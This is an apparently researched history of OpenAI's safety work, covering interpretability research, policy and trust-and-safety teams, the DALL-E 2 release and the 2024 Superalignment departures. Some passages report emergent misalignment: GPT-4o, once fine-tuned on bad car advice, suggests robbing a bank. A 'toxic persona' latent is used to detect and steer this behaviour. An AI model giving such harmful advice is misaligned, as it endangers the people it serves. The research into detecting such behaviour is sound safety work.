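Even a high score could be misleading. Gao found a neuron that fired at the end of phrases such as "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that it fired on every "stop" scored well, because the scoring barely penalised overly broad explanations. When outside researchers later tested the explanations with the highest confidence, they found high error rates and little or no evidence that the neurons affected the model's behaviour as the explanations implied.

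This was a poor account of how GPT-2 works, but it was more useful as a test of whether AI could do some of the tedious part of interpretability. Others soon made the method much cheaper. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, estimated that explaining 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with its own version, compared with roughly $200,000 with earlier methods.

Cammarata, from Olah's old team, had the original idea and showed that a simple version worked. William Saunders, who had worked on written criticism, designed the simulation and scoring, and he and Wu led the project. Saunders, posting as William S, says the team he later managed tried to understand features in context. The team produced Transformer Debugger, a tool that OpenAI released publicly. So OpenAI resumed interpretability research within Jan Leike's alignment team and never rebuilt Olah's group as it had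 been.

### Sparse autoencoders

A neuron that fires for both cats and cars has no good short explanation, so even a very capable model can't write one. The group's next project therefore used a *sparse autoencoder* to replace neurons with units that are easier to explain. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to describe a model's internal state using a few entries from a very long list. Researchers call these entries *latents* and hope that each one will stand for a single idea.

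Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4. At each token, they took the list of numbers *x* that GPT-4 had computed at a point about five-sixths of the way through the network. The autoencoder then calculated

$$z=\text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big), \qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b$$

The first step scores every latent, keeps the *k* highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The second uses the remaining scores to build *x̂*, a copy of *x*. (*b* is a fixed offset that the autoencoder also learns.) Training makes the copy as close to the original as possible. If *k* is 32, the autoencoder has to describe whatever GPT-4 is representing at that moment with 32 entries out of 16 million, so its copy is most accurate if the entries match patterns that recur.

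Large autoencoders tend to waste most of their capacity because many latents stop firing during training and never recover. In some of the group's tests, up to 90 percent of latents died this way. The researchers cut this to 7 percent in their largest autoencoder by changing how training started and adding a term that put dead latents back to use. Only 12 million of the 34 million latents in an Anthropic autoencoder from the same year were alive.

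The researchers then tested how much of GPT-4 the autoencoder had captured by replacing the original numbers with its copy and running the model. With the copy, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 percent of the computing power used to train GPT-4. The autoencoder scored 98.2 percent on a common measure that compares the damage from using the copy with the damage from deleting the numbers. Gao and colleagues thought that measure too flattering, because deleting the numbers does so much damage that even a bad copy scores well. They also wrote that many latents, especially in GPT-4, still did not have one clear meaning.

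OpenAI was now catching up with the company's former employees. OpenAI's paper takes its baseline design from *Towards Monosemanticity* and thanks Olah and several of his Anthropic colleagues for discussions. It also cites a related experiment that Goh had written up in 2016, so not all the earlier work it cites came from Anthropic.

The work came from the "Superalignment Interpretability team" and appeared in June 2024, a month after OpenAI disbanded Superalignment. In it, the team thanks Leike and Ilya Sutskever for leading Superalignment, and another manager, David Farhi, for supporting the project after they left. Some outsiders assumed that OpenAI's interpretability team was finished. In *Automated Interpretability*, course notes from that December, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) called it "departed but not forgotten".

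### Interpretability after Superalignment

Not everyone on the team had left. By November 2025 Dan Mossing, who had worked on the 2023 paper, was leading a mechanistic interpretability team at OpenAI, according to an MIT Technology Review article quoted by mishka_discord (2025). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the algorithms inside a neural network. Three publications from 2025 show what Mossing and his colleagues were doing.

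The most practical interpretability work began when researchers outside OpenAI discovered that training a model further on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security holes, may make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance. When someone then asked it for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank.

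The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents to compare GPT-4o's internal activity before and after such training. They artificially strengthened each of the 1,000 latents whose activity had risen most, and found ten that strongly affected misbehaviour. The most powerful seemed to represent a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o behave badly, and weakening it made the retrained models behave better. The latent's activity also distinguished the misaligned models from the well-behaved ones, and sometimes rose before the ordinary test detected any misbehaviour.

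This is the strongest evidence so far that OpenAI's interpretability work could help it catch a dangerous model. It was still a fairly easy test, because the researchers had caused the problem themselves, knew what kind of behaviour to look for and could compare the model with a version that didn't have the problem. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) followed it up that December with *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, in collaboration with OpenAI's Interpretability team.

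The other project pursued the second hope in *Zoom In*, that researchers might train a network to be understandable from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections for a person to trace.

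They then gave the models 20 simple tasks and looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could do each one. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall ability. One task was to close a quotation with the right mark. One neuron detected that a quotation had opened, another recorded whether the mark was single or double, and a later part of the network copied the answer to the end of the text.

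Another circuit tracked how deeply a list was nested by averaging over all the text so far. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model fail. It did fail, and so did ordinary models of similar ability when given long lists. Olah's team would have recognised this approach. A correct prediction about untested inputs is better evidence of understanding than a neat diagram of the circuit.

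But the models were tiny, and the researchers still spent about a day interpreting each circuit by hand. They wrote that such models are extremely inefficient and "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". Their early attempts to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one are more promising for safety, if they can be made to work on a model that people use. OpenAI released the sparse models, and other research has since built on them. In July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reported that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in such models can be understood individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

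### How much of the old team was left

The table counts members of the 2020 Clarity team among the authors of OpenAI's main interpretability papers.

| Date | Paper | Subject | Authors from the 2020 team |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Goh and colleagues | Neurons in CLIP | Cammarata, Goh, Olah, Petrov, Schubert |
| May 2023 | Bills and colleagues | Automated explanation of neurons | Cammarata, Goh |
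| June 2024 | Gao and colleagues | Sparse autoencoders on GPT-4 | Goh |
| June 2025 | Wang and colleagues | Latents behind misbehaviour | None |
| November 2025 | Gao and colleagues | Sparse language models | None |

The record suggests that OpenAI's interpretability research lapsed and that a new programme began later. Cammarata's idea linked the new programme to the earlier work, but the alignment team supplied its leaders and most of its staff. The second group has stayed together better than the first did. Its leaders left in 2024 and Saunders had also left, but the programme continued, with Gao and Mossing working on both the 2023 paper and the sparse models.

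Author lists can't show how much time anyone spent on a project, or whether the old team would have moved on to language models if Olah had stayed. That move seems likely, since he made it at Anthropic within a year, with several former OpenAI colleagues.

It is harder to say what OpenAI lost because of the gap. Anthropic worked on interpretability throughout, and Amodei has written that the goal of seeing clearly inside a model often felt very distant there too, and that AI as a whole was further ahead than interpretability. Two more years of work at OpenAI would probably not have changed that, but they might have given the company experienced people to examine GPT-4's internal workings before its release in March 2023. OpenAI has not published results from any such examination, and its first large study of the model's internal workings came out fifteen months after the launch.

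## Policy research, government relations and product safety

OpenAI does not seem to have appointed a single successor to Jack Clark and Daniela Amodei. Within about fourteen months of their exits, three people were in charge of their policy and product-safety work. Miles Brundage led policy research, Anna Makanju dealt with governments, and Dave Willner ran trust and safety, the technology industry's term for the staff who write and enforce rules for users. Only Brundage had worked at OpenAI before the split.

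### Brundage's team

Brundage joined OpenAI in 2018 as a research scientist on the policy team. He had a doctorate in the social dimensions of science and technology and had worked at Oxford and the US Department of Energy. By 2022 he was head of policy research. Gretchen Krueger, Sandhini Agarwal and Girish Sastry, who had all helped write the GPT-3 paper, also stayed after the split, so he did not have to build a team from scratch.

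In an August 2022 interview for SuperDataScience's *A.I. Policy at OpenAI*, Brundage described the team as a sort of "internal think tank". Its members studied how people could misuse OpenAI's models and how the models could cause unintended harm. They then worked with colleagues on remedies such as better training data, filters and rules for customers. OpenAI also used their findings when it talked to governments.

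When OpenAI built GPT-2, it had no product, and its main policy question was how to publish the research responsibly. Brundage, Clark, both Amodeis and Sutskever co-wrote a paper on GPT-2's policy implications in February 2019, according to The Obsolete Newsletter. Once GPT-3 had customers, Brundage's team had to answer narrower questions, such as which chatbots to allow and when a medical use was too risky. OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers, so it could watch what customers did and cut them off. That gave the policy researchers influence over how people used the model, and it also meant that much of their research was now about OpenAI's own products.

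OpenAI looked into whether people could use Codex, its code-writing model, to produce malware. Brundage said this "didn't seem to be like a huge deal" at Codex's level of ability. He worried more that programmers would trust the model too much and end up with buggy or insecure code.

The team also tried to influence other companies. In autumn 2021, around the time of a workshop on disinformation, staff from OpenAI and two smaller competitors, Cohere and AI21 Labs, compared the misuse they were seeing. They were already reading one another's rules and checking, for instance, how each company defined hate speech. The three companies then agreed on a joint statement, *Best practices for deploying language models*, which asked developers to publish and enforce usage rules, document their models' weaknesses and disclose what they learned about misuse. Microsoft and Google Cloud supported it. Brundage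 thought rules were pointless without enforcement, but the statement was voluntary, and a company that ignored it risked little more than embarrassment.

In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage credits his teams with starting OpenAI's external red-teaming programme, in which outsiders try to make a system misbehave before its release. He says they also drove the first several system cards, which describe a product's risks and safeguards. OpenAI still uses both external red-teaming and system cards.

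### Trust and safety

Willner had written Facebook's first systematic content policies and later built Airbnb's community policy team, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Dave Willner*. He left Airbnb in 2021, consulted for OpenAI and then became its first head of trust and safety. NDTV's *Amid Job Pressure, OpenAI's Head Of Trust And Safety Steps Down* (2023) dates the appointment to February 2022. By then, customers had been using GPT-3 for about twenty months.

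Other people had therefore built the early controls. Rosie Campbell, for instance, arrived in mid-2021 to help set up safety policies and procedures for the API, and later moved to Brundage's team. OpenAI reviewed what customers planned to build, and limited how much text they could generate and how fast. Brundage told SuperDataScience that a customer who wanted to go from one million to ten million tokens a month might have to explain the purpose and list the safeguards. OpenAI limited speed to hinder spammers, who need far more text than an ordinary customer.

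OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, which Brundage, Jan Leike and six colleagues published in March 2022, is the best account of what these controls caught. They thanked Clark, by then at Anthropic, and others for feedback. OpenAI had prepared mainly for misleading political content, and for malware once it released Codex. It stopped hundreds of actors from misusing GPT-3, but their purposes were much more varied than it had planned for, and included writing spam for dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies.

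The amount of spam OpenAI found doesn't show that propaganda was rare. OpenAI gave no breakdown of the cases and said only that it was looking for ways to share statistics. It may have found so much spam partly because spam is easy to find. Spammers need volume and have little reason to be subtle, whereas a professional propaganda team can take the trouble to look like an ordinary customer.

The finding about long texts is more convincing because OpenAI tested it. In earlier influence operations, people had written long misleading articles by hand, so OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's outputs. A pilot with a few customers then showed that such caps had little effect on how often people broke the rules. Brundage and his co-authors came to think that short posts, which make misleading content look popular or help it spread, could be the greater danger. OpenAI would have found this hard to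 learn without customers, which supports Mira Murati's argument for learning from deployment.

They also admitted that OpenAI had at first thought of GPT-3 as an internal research project, and had filtered toxic text out of its training data less aggressively than it might have for a product. OpenAI had also been slow to deal with some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them. Academic tests were not much help, because some measured only one narrow kind of bias, such as stereotypes about men's and women's jobs, and others used multiple-choice questions, although customers were mostly asking GPT-3 to write. OpenAI therefore built its own classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to detect erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm. It also used them to clean the training data for later models.

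Willner left in July 2023 after seventeen months, during which OpenAI launched ChatGPT and GPT-4. He wrote on LinkedIn that the job was putting pressure on his family life. Murati took over the trust and safety team temporarily, and Willner agreed to advise it until the end of the year, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's head of trust and safety steps down* (2023). It was the second time in three years that she had taken on safety work after the person in charge left.

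### DALL-E 2 from testing to public release

In April 2022, OpenAI introduced DALL-E 2, which generates images from written descriptions. Policy researchers, trust and safety staff and outside testers all worked on its release, and OpenAI published enough about the process for readers to follow it from start to finish.

OpenAI's earliest safeguard was to remove the most explicit sexual and violent images from the training data, on the theory that a model trained without images of naked people couldn't generate them. Brundage told SuperDataScience that this made his team's job easier later, because they had fewer hostile prompts to worry about. But the filter also removed too many ordinary pictures of women. The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects* reports that filtering reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the data by about 14 percent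 and "man" by about 6 percent. One possible reason is that the filtering classifiers were biased.

OpenAI corrected this by giving the under-represented images more weight in training. As a simplified example, if 86 of every 100 pictures of women remain after filtering, counting each remaining picture about 1.16 times restores the original balance. After the correction, both words were within about 1 percent of their original frequency.

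In February 2022, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws in DALL-E 2. One of their main recommendations was to let only trusted people use it at first, and OpenAI agreed. According to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), about 400 people had access that spring. They were employees, board members and hand-picked academics and artists, and none could use it commercially. OpenAI had been less careful with GPT-3, letting selected companies build products on it while scholars were still testing it for bias. Agarwal had told the same reporter in 2021 that "maybe that should change for future models".

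The testing did not remove the model's biases. DALL-E 2 drew men more often than women when a prompt did not specify gender, and its pictures of lawyers and flight attendants followed racial and gender stereotypes. OpenAI publicly described these problems before it had a remedy. Brundage told Vox that nobody had a foolproof answer to bias, so a large part of the work was being open with users about what was still wrong.

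By 18 May, users had made more than 3 million images. Jang (2022) reported in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that OpenAI's systems had flagged less than 0.05 percent of the images people downloaded or shared publicly, and that human reviewers confirmed about 30 percent of those as violations. Even if users had downloaded or shared all 3 million, that would be fewer than 1,500 flagged images and about 450 confirmed violations. OpenAI closed the accounts responsible and began to admit up to 1,000 new users a week. The low rate is somewhat reassuring, but it is weak evidence of how the public would behave, because OpenAI had chosen most of these users. It also excludes any violations the systems missed.

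At the start of the preview, OpenAI let people upload and alter pictures of themselves. Brundage's team then concluded that this was one of the riskier features, because a user could upload someone else's picture and put that person in a humiliating scene. OpenAI also asked early users not to share realistic images that included faces. By July it was rejecting uploads with realistic faces, along with attempts to depict celebrities and politicians. Users could still create realistic pictures of people who did not exist.

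That month OpenAI also introduced a partial remedy for bias. When a prompt described a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter", the system now produced a more varied set of people. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reported that users were 12 times more likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds. It gave no starting figure, so this could mean a rise from 1 percent to 12 percent or from 8 percent to 96. OpenAI applied the technique to the system around the model without retraining the model itself, which presumably kept the associations it had learned.

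DALL-E 2 went into public beta in July, about five months after the outside testing began. OpenAI had published a system card that covered the model, its filters and usage limits, and the strengths and limitations of the red-teaming. Brundage hoped that other developers would use the card as a kind of cookbook. OpenAI later published a similar document for DALL-E 3.

The phased release gave OpenAI time to fix problems it had missed or misjudged, and the changes to the rules on faces are good evidence that it used the time well. It did less about the risk of encouraging competitors. OpenAI had warned in its risk document that even a harmless preview might lead others to invest more in similar technology. Brundage told Vox that some researchers at the company were keen to release DALL-E 2 because they saw others catching up. He also told SuperDataScience that people were trying to build a version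 with no rules. Later, in August 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download and run without OpenAI's filters.

The credits on OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* page list five people under research and another nineteen, including Brundage, Krueger and Willner, under a single heading for communications, policy, legal, operations, safety and security. By 2022 OpenAI's policy researchers were part of the team that launched its products.

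### Dealing with governments

Anna Makanju became OpenAI's head of public policy in 2021, in September according to BusinessDay, about nine months after Clark left. She had worked on European and Russian affairs at the Pentagon and the National Security Council, and had advised Joe Biden when he was vice president, according to Stanford Law School's *Anna Makanju*. She then worked for SpaceX on expanding access to satellite internet, and for Facebook on its policies about election interference and content.

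Under Clark, much of the policy team's best-known work was research that other AI developers could read and imitate, such as the paper on GPT-2. Meyer (2024) writes in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that OpenAI hired Makanju to oversee its first outreach to officials in Washington and around the world. Brundage saw a need for both research and government outreach. He expected powerful models without safeguards to become widely available eventually, whatever OpenAI did, and he wanted governments to prepare for that.

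ChatGPT made governments much more interested in AI. In May 2023 Sam Altman testified before the US Senate, explaining how language models work and which ones OpenAI offered (*Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate*). By 2024 OpenAI was taking sides on particular bills. Despite years of speaking in favour of regulation, it formally opposed SB 1047, a California bill that The Obsolete Newsletter calls the first major binding AI safety bill in the United States. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. OpenAI's opposition doesn't prove hypocrisy, since a company can support regulation and still think a particular bill is bad. But by then its public policy staff were defending its position on laws that would bind it, which is hard to combine with disinterested research on what those laws should be.

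OpenAI's public policy work grew while its policy research shrank. Makanju became vice president of global affairs and later vice president of global impact, while Chris Lehane, a veteran political operative who had worked at Airbnb, took over global affairs. The expansion has continued, and Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reports three senior hires for state policy alone, who between them have Republican and Democratic connections. One is Jessica Schumer, a former Obama administration official and the daughter of the Senate's Democratic leader, who will oversee the Northeast.

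### The end of AGI Readiness

Brundage's last title at OpenAI was senior advisor for AGI readiness. His team, renamed AGI Readiness, studied whether OpenAI and the rest of the world were prepared to manage increasingly capable systems. He reported his conclusions to OpenAI's executives and board.

Meyer reports that Brundage had once worked on safety testing methods and current questions of national and international governance, but ended up dealing only with the arrival of a possible superhuman AGI. Makanju and Lehane had taken over some of his research on nearer-term policy. In October 2024, OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, also took over Brundage's economic research group, which Pamela Mishkin had led.

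On 23 October 2024, Brundage announced that he was leaving and the AGI Readiness team was being broken up. Its economists went to Chatterji and the others to various teams. Some projects went to Mission Alignment, a team that Josh Achiam was building. Campbell soon left as well, citing the end of AGI Readiness and Brundage's departure, according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*.

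Brundage gave several reasons for leaving and said he could not easily rank them. He lacked time for topics he considered important. He also found it hard to write about everything he wanted to, because OpenAI had become so prominent and so many people reviewed what it published. He thought some limits on publishing were reasonable in a company, and had helped write OpenAI's own rules, but for him "the constraints have become too much". He wanted to be, and to seem, less biased, because people often dismiss the industry's warnings about rapid AI progress as hype. He had also already told OpenAI's leaders much of what he thought they needed to do.

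He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI, and that he did not think OpenAI's leadership would find this controversial. He left open the separate question of whether they were on track to be ready in time.

Some outsiders looked for a less friendly explanation. Meyer suggests that losing the economists may have finally prompted Brundage to leave, after years in which new senior staff took over parts of his job. The Obsolete Newsletter quotes a reader who inferred that Brundage stopped advising the executives because they weren't listening. It also suggests that he may have kept his criticism mild to avoid discouraging other safety-minded people from joining. These readings are possible, and Brundage had reasons to be tactful, since Altman had commented on a draft of his post. But his farewell message to the staff fits them less well. He told colleagues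 that people almost always overestimate the downsides of raising concerns, and that they had an obligation to speak up. He probably would not have said this if he believed that OpenAI had pushed him out for raising concerns.

Few of the people who had written OpenAI's early policy research still worked there by then. The Obsolete Newsletter checked four papers that Brundage had co-written in 2019 and 2020, and found that only 5 of the 29 authors who had worked at OpenAI remained. The 29 may include some people twice, and the departures reflect the high turnover of young companies as well as disputes about safety.

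### How independent was the research?

In December 2020, Murati promised to keep research on AI's effects independent of product goals. Critics say OpenAI's policy research nevertheless came to serve the company's products and political interests.

Policy research at OpenAI did become less independent after the split, but it is easy to exaggerate how independent it had been before. The 2019 paper on GPT-2 was also about a release that OpenAI was managing, and some of the people who wrote it had built the model or ran the company. After the split, policy researchers continued to publish work that was awkward for OpenAI. In March 2022 they wrote that the models might already be having a significant effect on employment. They also published a research agenda on how Codex would affect jobs and invited outsiders to help carry it out. The material on DALL-E 2 was candid about the model's stereotypes.

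Most of these publications concerned problems that OpenAI could fix or effects that nobody yet understood. Companies find it harder to publish research that gives people a reason to restrict their business, and the later complaints are mainly about this difficulty. Brundage's remarks about publishing limits are one example. Meyer recalls another from 2023, when Altman rebuked Helen Toner, then a director, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI.

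The most relevant complaint came from the economic research group that had once been part of AGI Readiness. Tom Cunningham, one of its economists, left in September 2025. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, he wrote to colleagues that there was a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other member had left in the preceding months. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, defended the company in an internal message. Cunningham described pressure and limits on what the group could publish, but his account does not show that OpenAI altered anyone's results.

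OpenAI's general defence is that product work improves policy research and that safety often helps sales. By 2022 it had good examples of both. Customers' behaviour had shown that some of its fears about disinformation were misplaced, and customers preferred InstructGPT, which had begun as alignment research. OpenAI conceded that commercial goals would sometimes conflict with safety and policy research, and said it was committed to funding that research even then. When Brundage left, a spokesperson told CNBC that the company fully supported his decision to work outside the industry, according to NBC DFW. OpenAI offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models.

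The offer counts in OpenAI's favour, because a company that wanted to silence Brundage would have had little reason to help him publish elsewhere. But it doesn't resolve the complaint about research inside the company. OpenAI's head of policy research had to leave to write freely, which suggests that by 2024 the company was no longer fully keeping its 2020 promise.

Brundage still thought OpenAI needed people inside who would argue for good policies, and he advised most readers who had the chance to work there to take it. But he believed that policy research, more often than safety and security work, was better done outside a company, where he could be more independent. He was slow to accept OpenAI's help because money or special access might compromise that independence. He now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, according to Lawfare's *Miles Brundage*. After leaving,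 he knew less about what the newest models could do, but he thought public information was enough to make the case for urgency.

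## How the departures of 2020–2021 and 2024 compare

The alignment team that OpenAI rebuilt under Jan Leike lasted a little over three years. Most of its members moved into Superalignment in July 2023, and OpenAI disbanded Superalignment in May 2024 after both of its leaders resigned. The company had lost the heads of its alignment work twice in under four years. After the first loss, it hired a replacement and kept the team together, but after the second it spread the work across the company.

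### The end of Superalignment

In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), published on 5 July, Leike and Ilya Sutskever gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, AI much more capable than people. They expected RLHF to fail on such systems, and they kept the 2022 plan to have AI do much of the research. They planned to test their safeguards by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether they could detect the problem. Leike tweeted that most of the previous alignment team had joined them, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

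OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", which left the schedule open. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to six people familiar with the team's work. One said there had never been a clear way to calculate the share. The promise might have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

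All six said that the team never received anything close to 20 percent. Superalignment existed for only ten months, and at 5 percent a year it would have been due about 4 percent by the time it closed, so the shortfall alone doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise. The company's handling of computing requests is stronger evidence against it. OpenAI set computing budgets each quarter and let researchers ask for extra "flex" capacity in between, but its leaders routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. OpenAI also could not have given the team most of the computing power in the fourth year, because the team no longer existed by then. It could in principle have counted alignment work elsewhere, because the announcement said that many teams would contribute. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

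Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati took part in the decisions. Murati had been responsible for both safety and products since December 2020. Products and other research groups also needed chips, and neither she nor McGrew gave Kahn their account. Still, the refusals are better evidence about combining those two jobs than the India test or the Bing launch, because Murati was helping to weigh long-term safety research against the company's other uses for its chips, and the decisions usually went against the safety research.

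The team published its weak-to-strong experiments in December 2023, but one of Kahn's sources said the shortage of chips held back its more ambitious ideas.

One of Kahn's six sources said the team had been short of chips from the start. The other five said the trouble got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with the other directors to dismiss Sam Altman and had to give him the news. Sutskever soon said he regretted it, lost his board seat when Altman returned, and never came back to work. Some reports said he led Superalignment remotely, but Kahn's sources said he had no access to its work after that November. In their view, he had been the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments over computing power.

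Sutskever announced his departure in mid-May 2024. Leike resigned the same week and explained why on X on 17 May, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. Sutskever's farewell was much friendlier. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI.

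OpenAI told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was reassigning them. The company said it had started integrating their work into its other research teams "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). If so, the resignations weren't the only reason for the breakup. The plan may even have contributed to Leike's decision to resign, though his public complaints were about priorities and resources.

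### Who left in 2024

| | 2020–2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 7 to 13 who went to Anthropic, plus Christiano | About 14 by August, with more later in the year |
| Share of safety staff | Very roughly 15 to 35 percent | About half of those working on long-term risk, by one estimate |
| Most senior | Two vice presidents | The chief scientist, a co-founder |
| Destination | Nearly all to one new company | Several, including Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence |
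| Public statements | Friendly or vague for years | Some sharp criticism within days |
| Exit contracts | Mutual non-disparagement for Anthropic's founders | One-sided terms tied to vested equity, mostly withdrawn in May 2024 |
| Outside scrutiny | A few news reports and forum threads | Leaked contracts, watchdog reports and court filings |
| Alignment work afterwards | One team under a leader from outside | Spread across research teams |

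The estimate for 2024 comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI and quit that April. He told Goldman for *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 were left in August, a loss of about 47 percent. If each figure could be off by two people, the loss was between 36 and 56 percent.

Kokotajlo's number of departures is probably about right. Goldman's article names twelve former employees who fit the description: Sutskever, Leike, John Schulman, Jeff Wu, Collin Burns, Steven Bills, William Saunders, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Jonathan Uesato, Yuri Burda, Todor Markov and Kokotajlo himself. His starting figure of 30 is harder to check. Superalignment alone still had about 25 people when OpenAI disbanded it, and other teams had people who worked on long-term risk. If the starting figure had been 40, fourteen departures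 would be 35 percent. OpenAI did not give Goldman an alternative figure. A spokesperson said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

"Nearly half" is therefore plausible for the group Kokotajlo had in mind, people worried about systems that did not exist yet, but far too high for everyone at OpenAI who worked on safety. Leike said in 2023 that probably more than 100 people there worked on alignment, counting those who used RLHF to improve products. Fourteen departures would be less than 14 percent of them. Kokotajlo's estimate also covers most of a year, during which any company loses some staff, whereas the founders of Anthropic left within weeks.

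In 2020–2021, OpenAI lost the managers of its alignment team but few of its researchers. In 2024 it lost both managers and researchers, including Wu, Burns, Saunders and Bills, who had done much of the research through which OpenAI recovered from the first departures.

Even so, OpenAI had more safety staff in August 2024 than in early 2021. Kokotajlo counted 16 remaining, while Leike remembered three to five people working on RLHF in 2021. But those 16 had a harder job, because the company had grown a great deal and its models were far more capable.

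Sutskever had a higher standing than anyone who left in 2020, but he had been absent for six months when he left in 2024. Dario Amodei was running research when he resigned. OpenAI therefore lost more active leaders in 2020, including several who knew how to build the next model. Most of the people Kokotajlo counted in 2024 had specialised in safety. OpenAI could train its next model on time without them, so it had less commercial reason to replace them quickly.

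Of those who left in 2024, Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, a company that works only on building superintelligence safely, while Leike, Schulman and Markov went to Anthropic. Kokotajlo told Goldman that the departures had not been coordinated and that people were "sort of individually giving up". Anthropic's founders, by contrast, had left as a group, with lawyers, a plan for a company and a list of colleagues they wanted to recruit.

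### What the leavers could say

The people who left said little publicly in 2021 beyond wanting a more focused research effort, whereas the public heard detailed complaints within days of the 2024 departures. Leike wanted OpenAI to spend much more effort on security, monitoring, preparedness for dangerous capabilities, and the effects of AI on society, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*. He wrote that he was "concerned we aren't on a trajectory to get there".

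That summer, Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the dangers of AGI, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what it published. Miles Brundage made a milder complaint about publishing limits when he left two months later. Kokotajlo and Saunders also wrote to the senator sponsoring California's SB 1047 that OpenAI's objections to the bill "do not seem in good faith".

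These complaints can't be assumed to represent everyone who left. Kokotajlo said he could not speak for all his former colleagues, but he suspected many shared his fear that OpenAI was close to building AGI and not ready for it. Several people on Goldman's list do not appear to have publicly explained their departures at the time. The founders' politeness in 2021 is also weak evidence that they had fewer grievances. By early 2026, Amodei was comparing OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies in messages to colleagues, according to To Vima.

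The exit contracts of 2024 were meant to prevent this kind of public criticism. Departing employees who did not sign a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI risked losing their vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned as pay. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper's finding that even acknowledging the agreement broke it. Former staff therefore could not warn others about the contract or explain why they were saying so little.

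Altman apologised after Piper reported the terms for Vox in May 2024. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and wrote of the clause, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Within days, according to Gizmodo, Vox obtained documents showing that Altman and other executives had signed terms that put former employees' equity at risk. The signatures don't prove that he lied, because executives sign many documents they haven't read closely, but he did have the information in front of him. Vox also found a pattern of pressure on staff to sign.

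On 23 May 2024 OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, whether or not they had signed its exit agreement. It also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork and released people from existing promises "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress the terms had caused.

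Some outsiders weren't reassured. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post, estimated that the contracts had silenced hundreds of former employees, and noted how few had publicly confirmed their release. It invited anyone free of such obligations to say so, so that silence would suggest a person was still bound. This inference works only if most people who are free to speak respond, and many have ordinary reasons not to, such as a dislike of publicity. OpenAI would also have taken a large and pointless risk by announcing a release and then secretly withholding it from many people, so the doubters were probably wrong about most former employees.

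The exception for mutual non-disparagement agreements probably covered Anthropic's founders. If so, OpenAI released hundreds of less powerful people in 2024, but it and the founders remained bound not to disparage each other. Sutskever's agreement was reportedly mutual too, which may help explain his friendly farewell. Leike posted his thread six days before OpenAI withdrew the one-sided terms.

The founders got a mutual agreement because they negotiated as a group, had lawyers and could do OpenAI real damage, not because OpenAI treated everyone fairly in 2020. An ordinary employee who resigned alone had much less bargaining power. The one-sided contracts predated the 2024 departures, and Jacob Hilton, who left earlier, was bound by one. Some of the less senior people who left in early 2021 may have received terms closer to Hilton's than to Amodei's.

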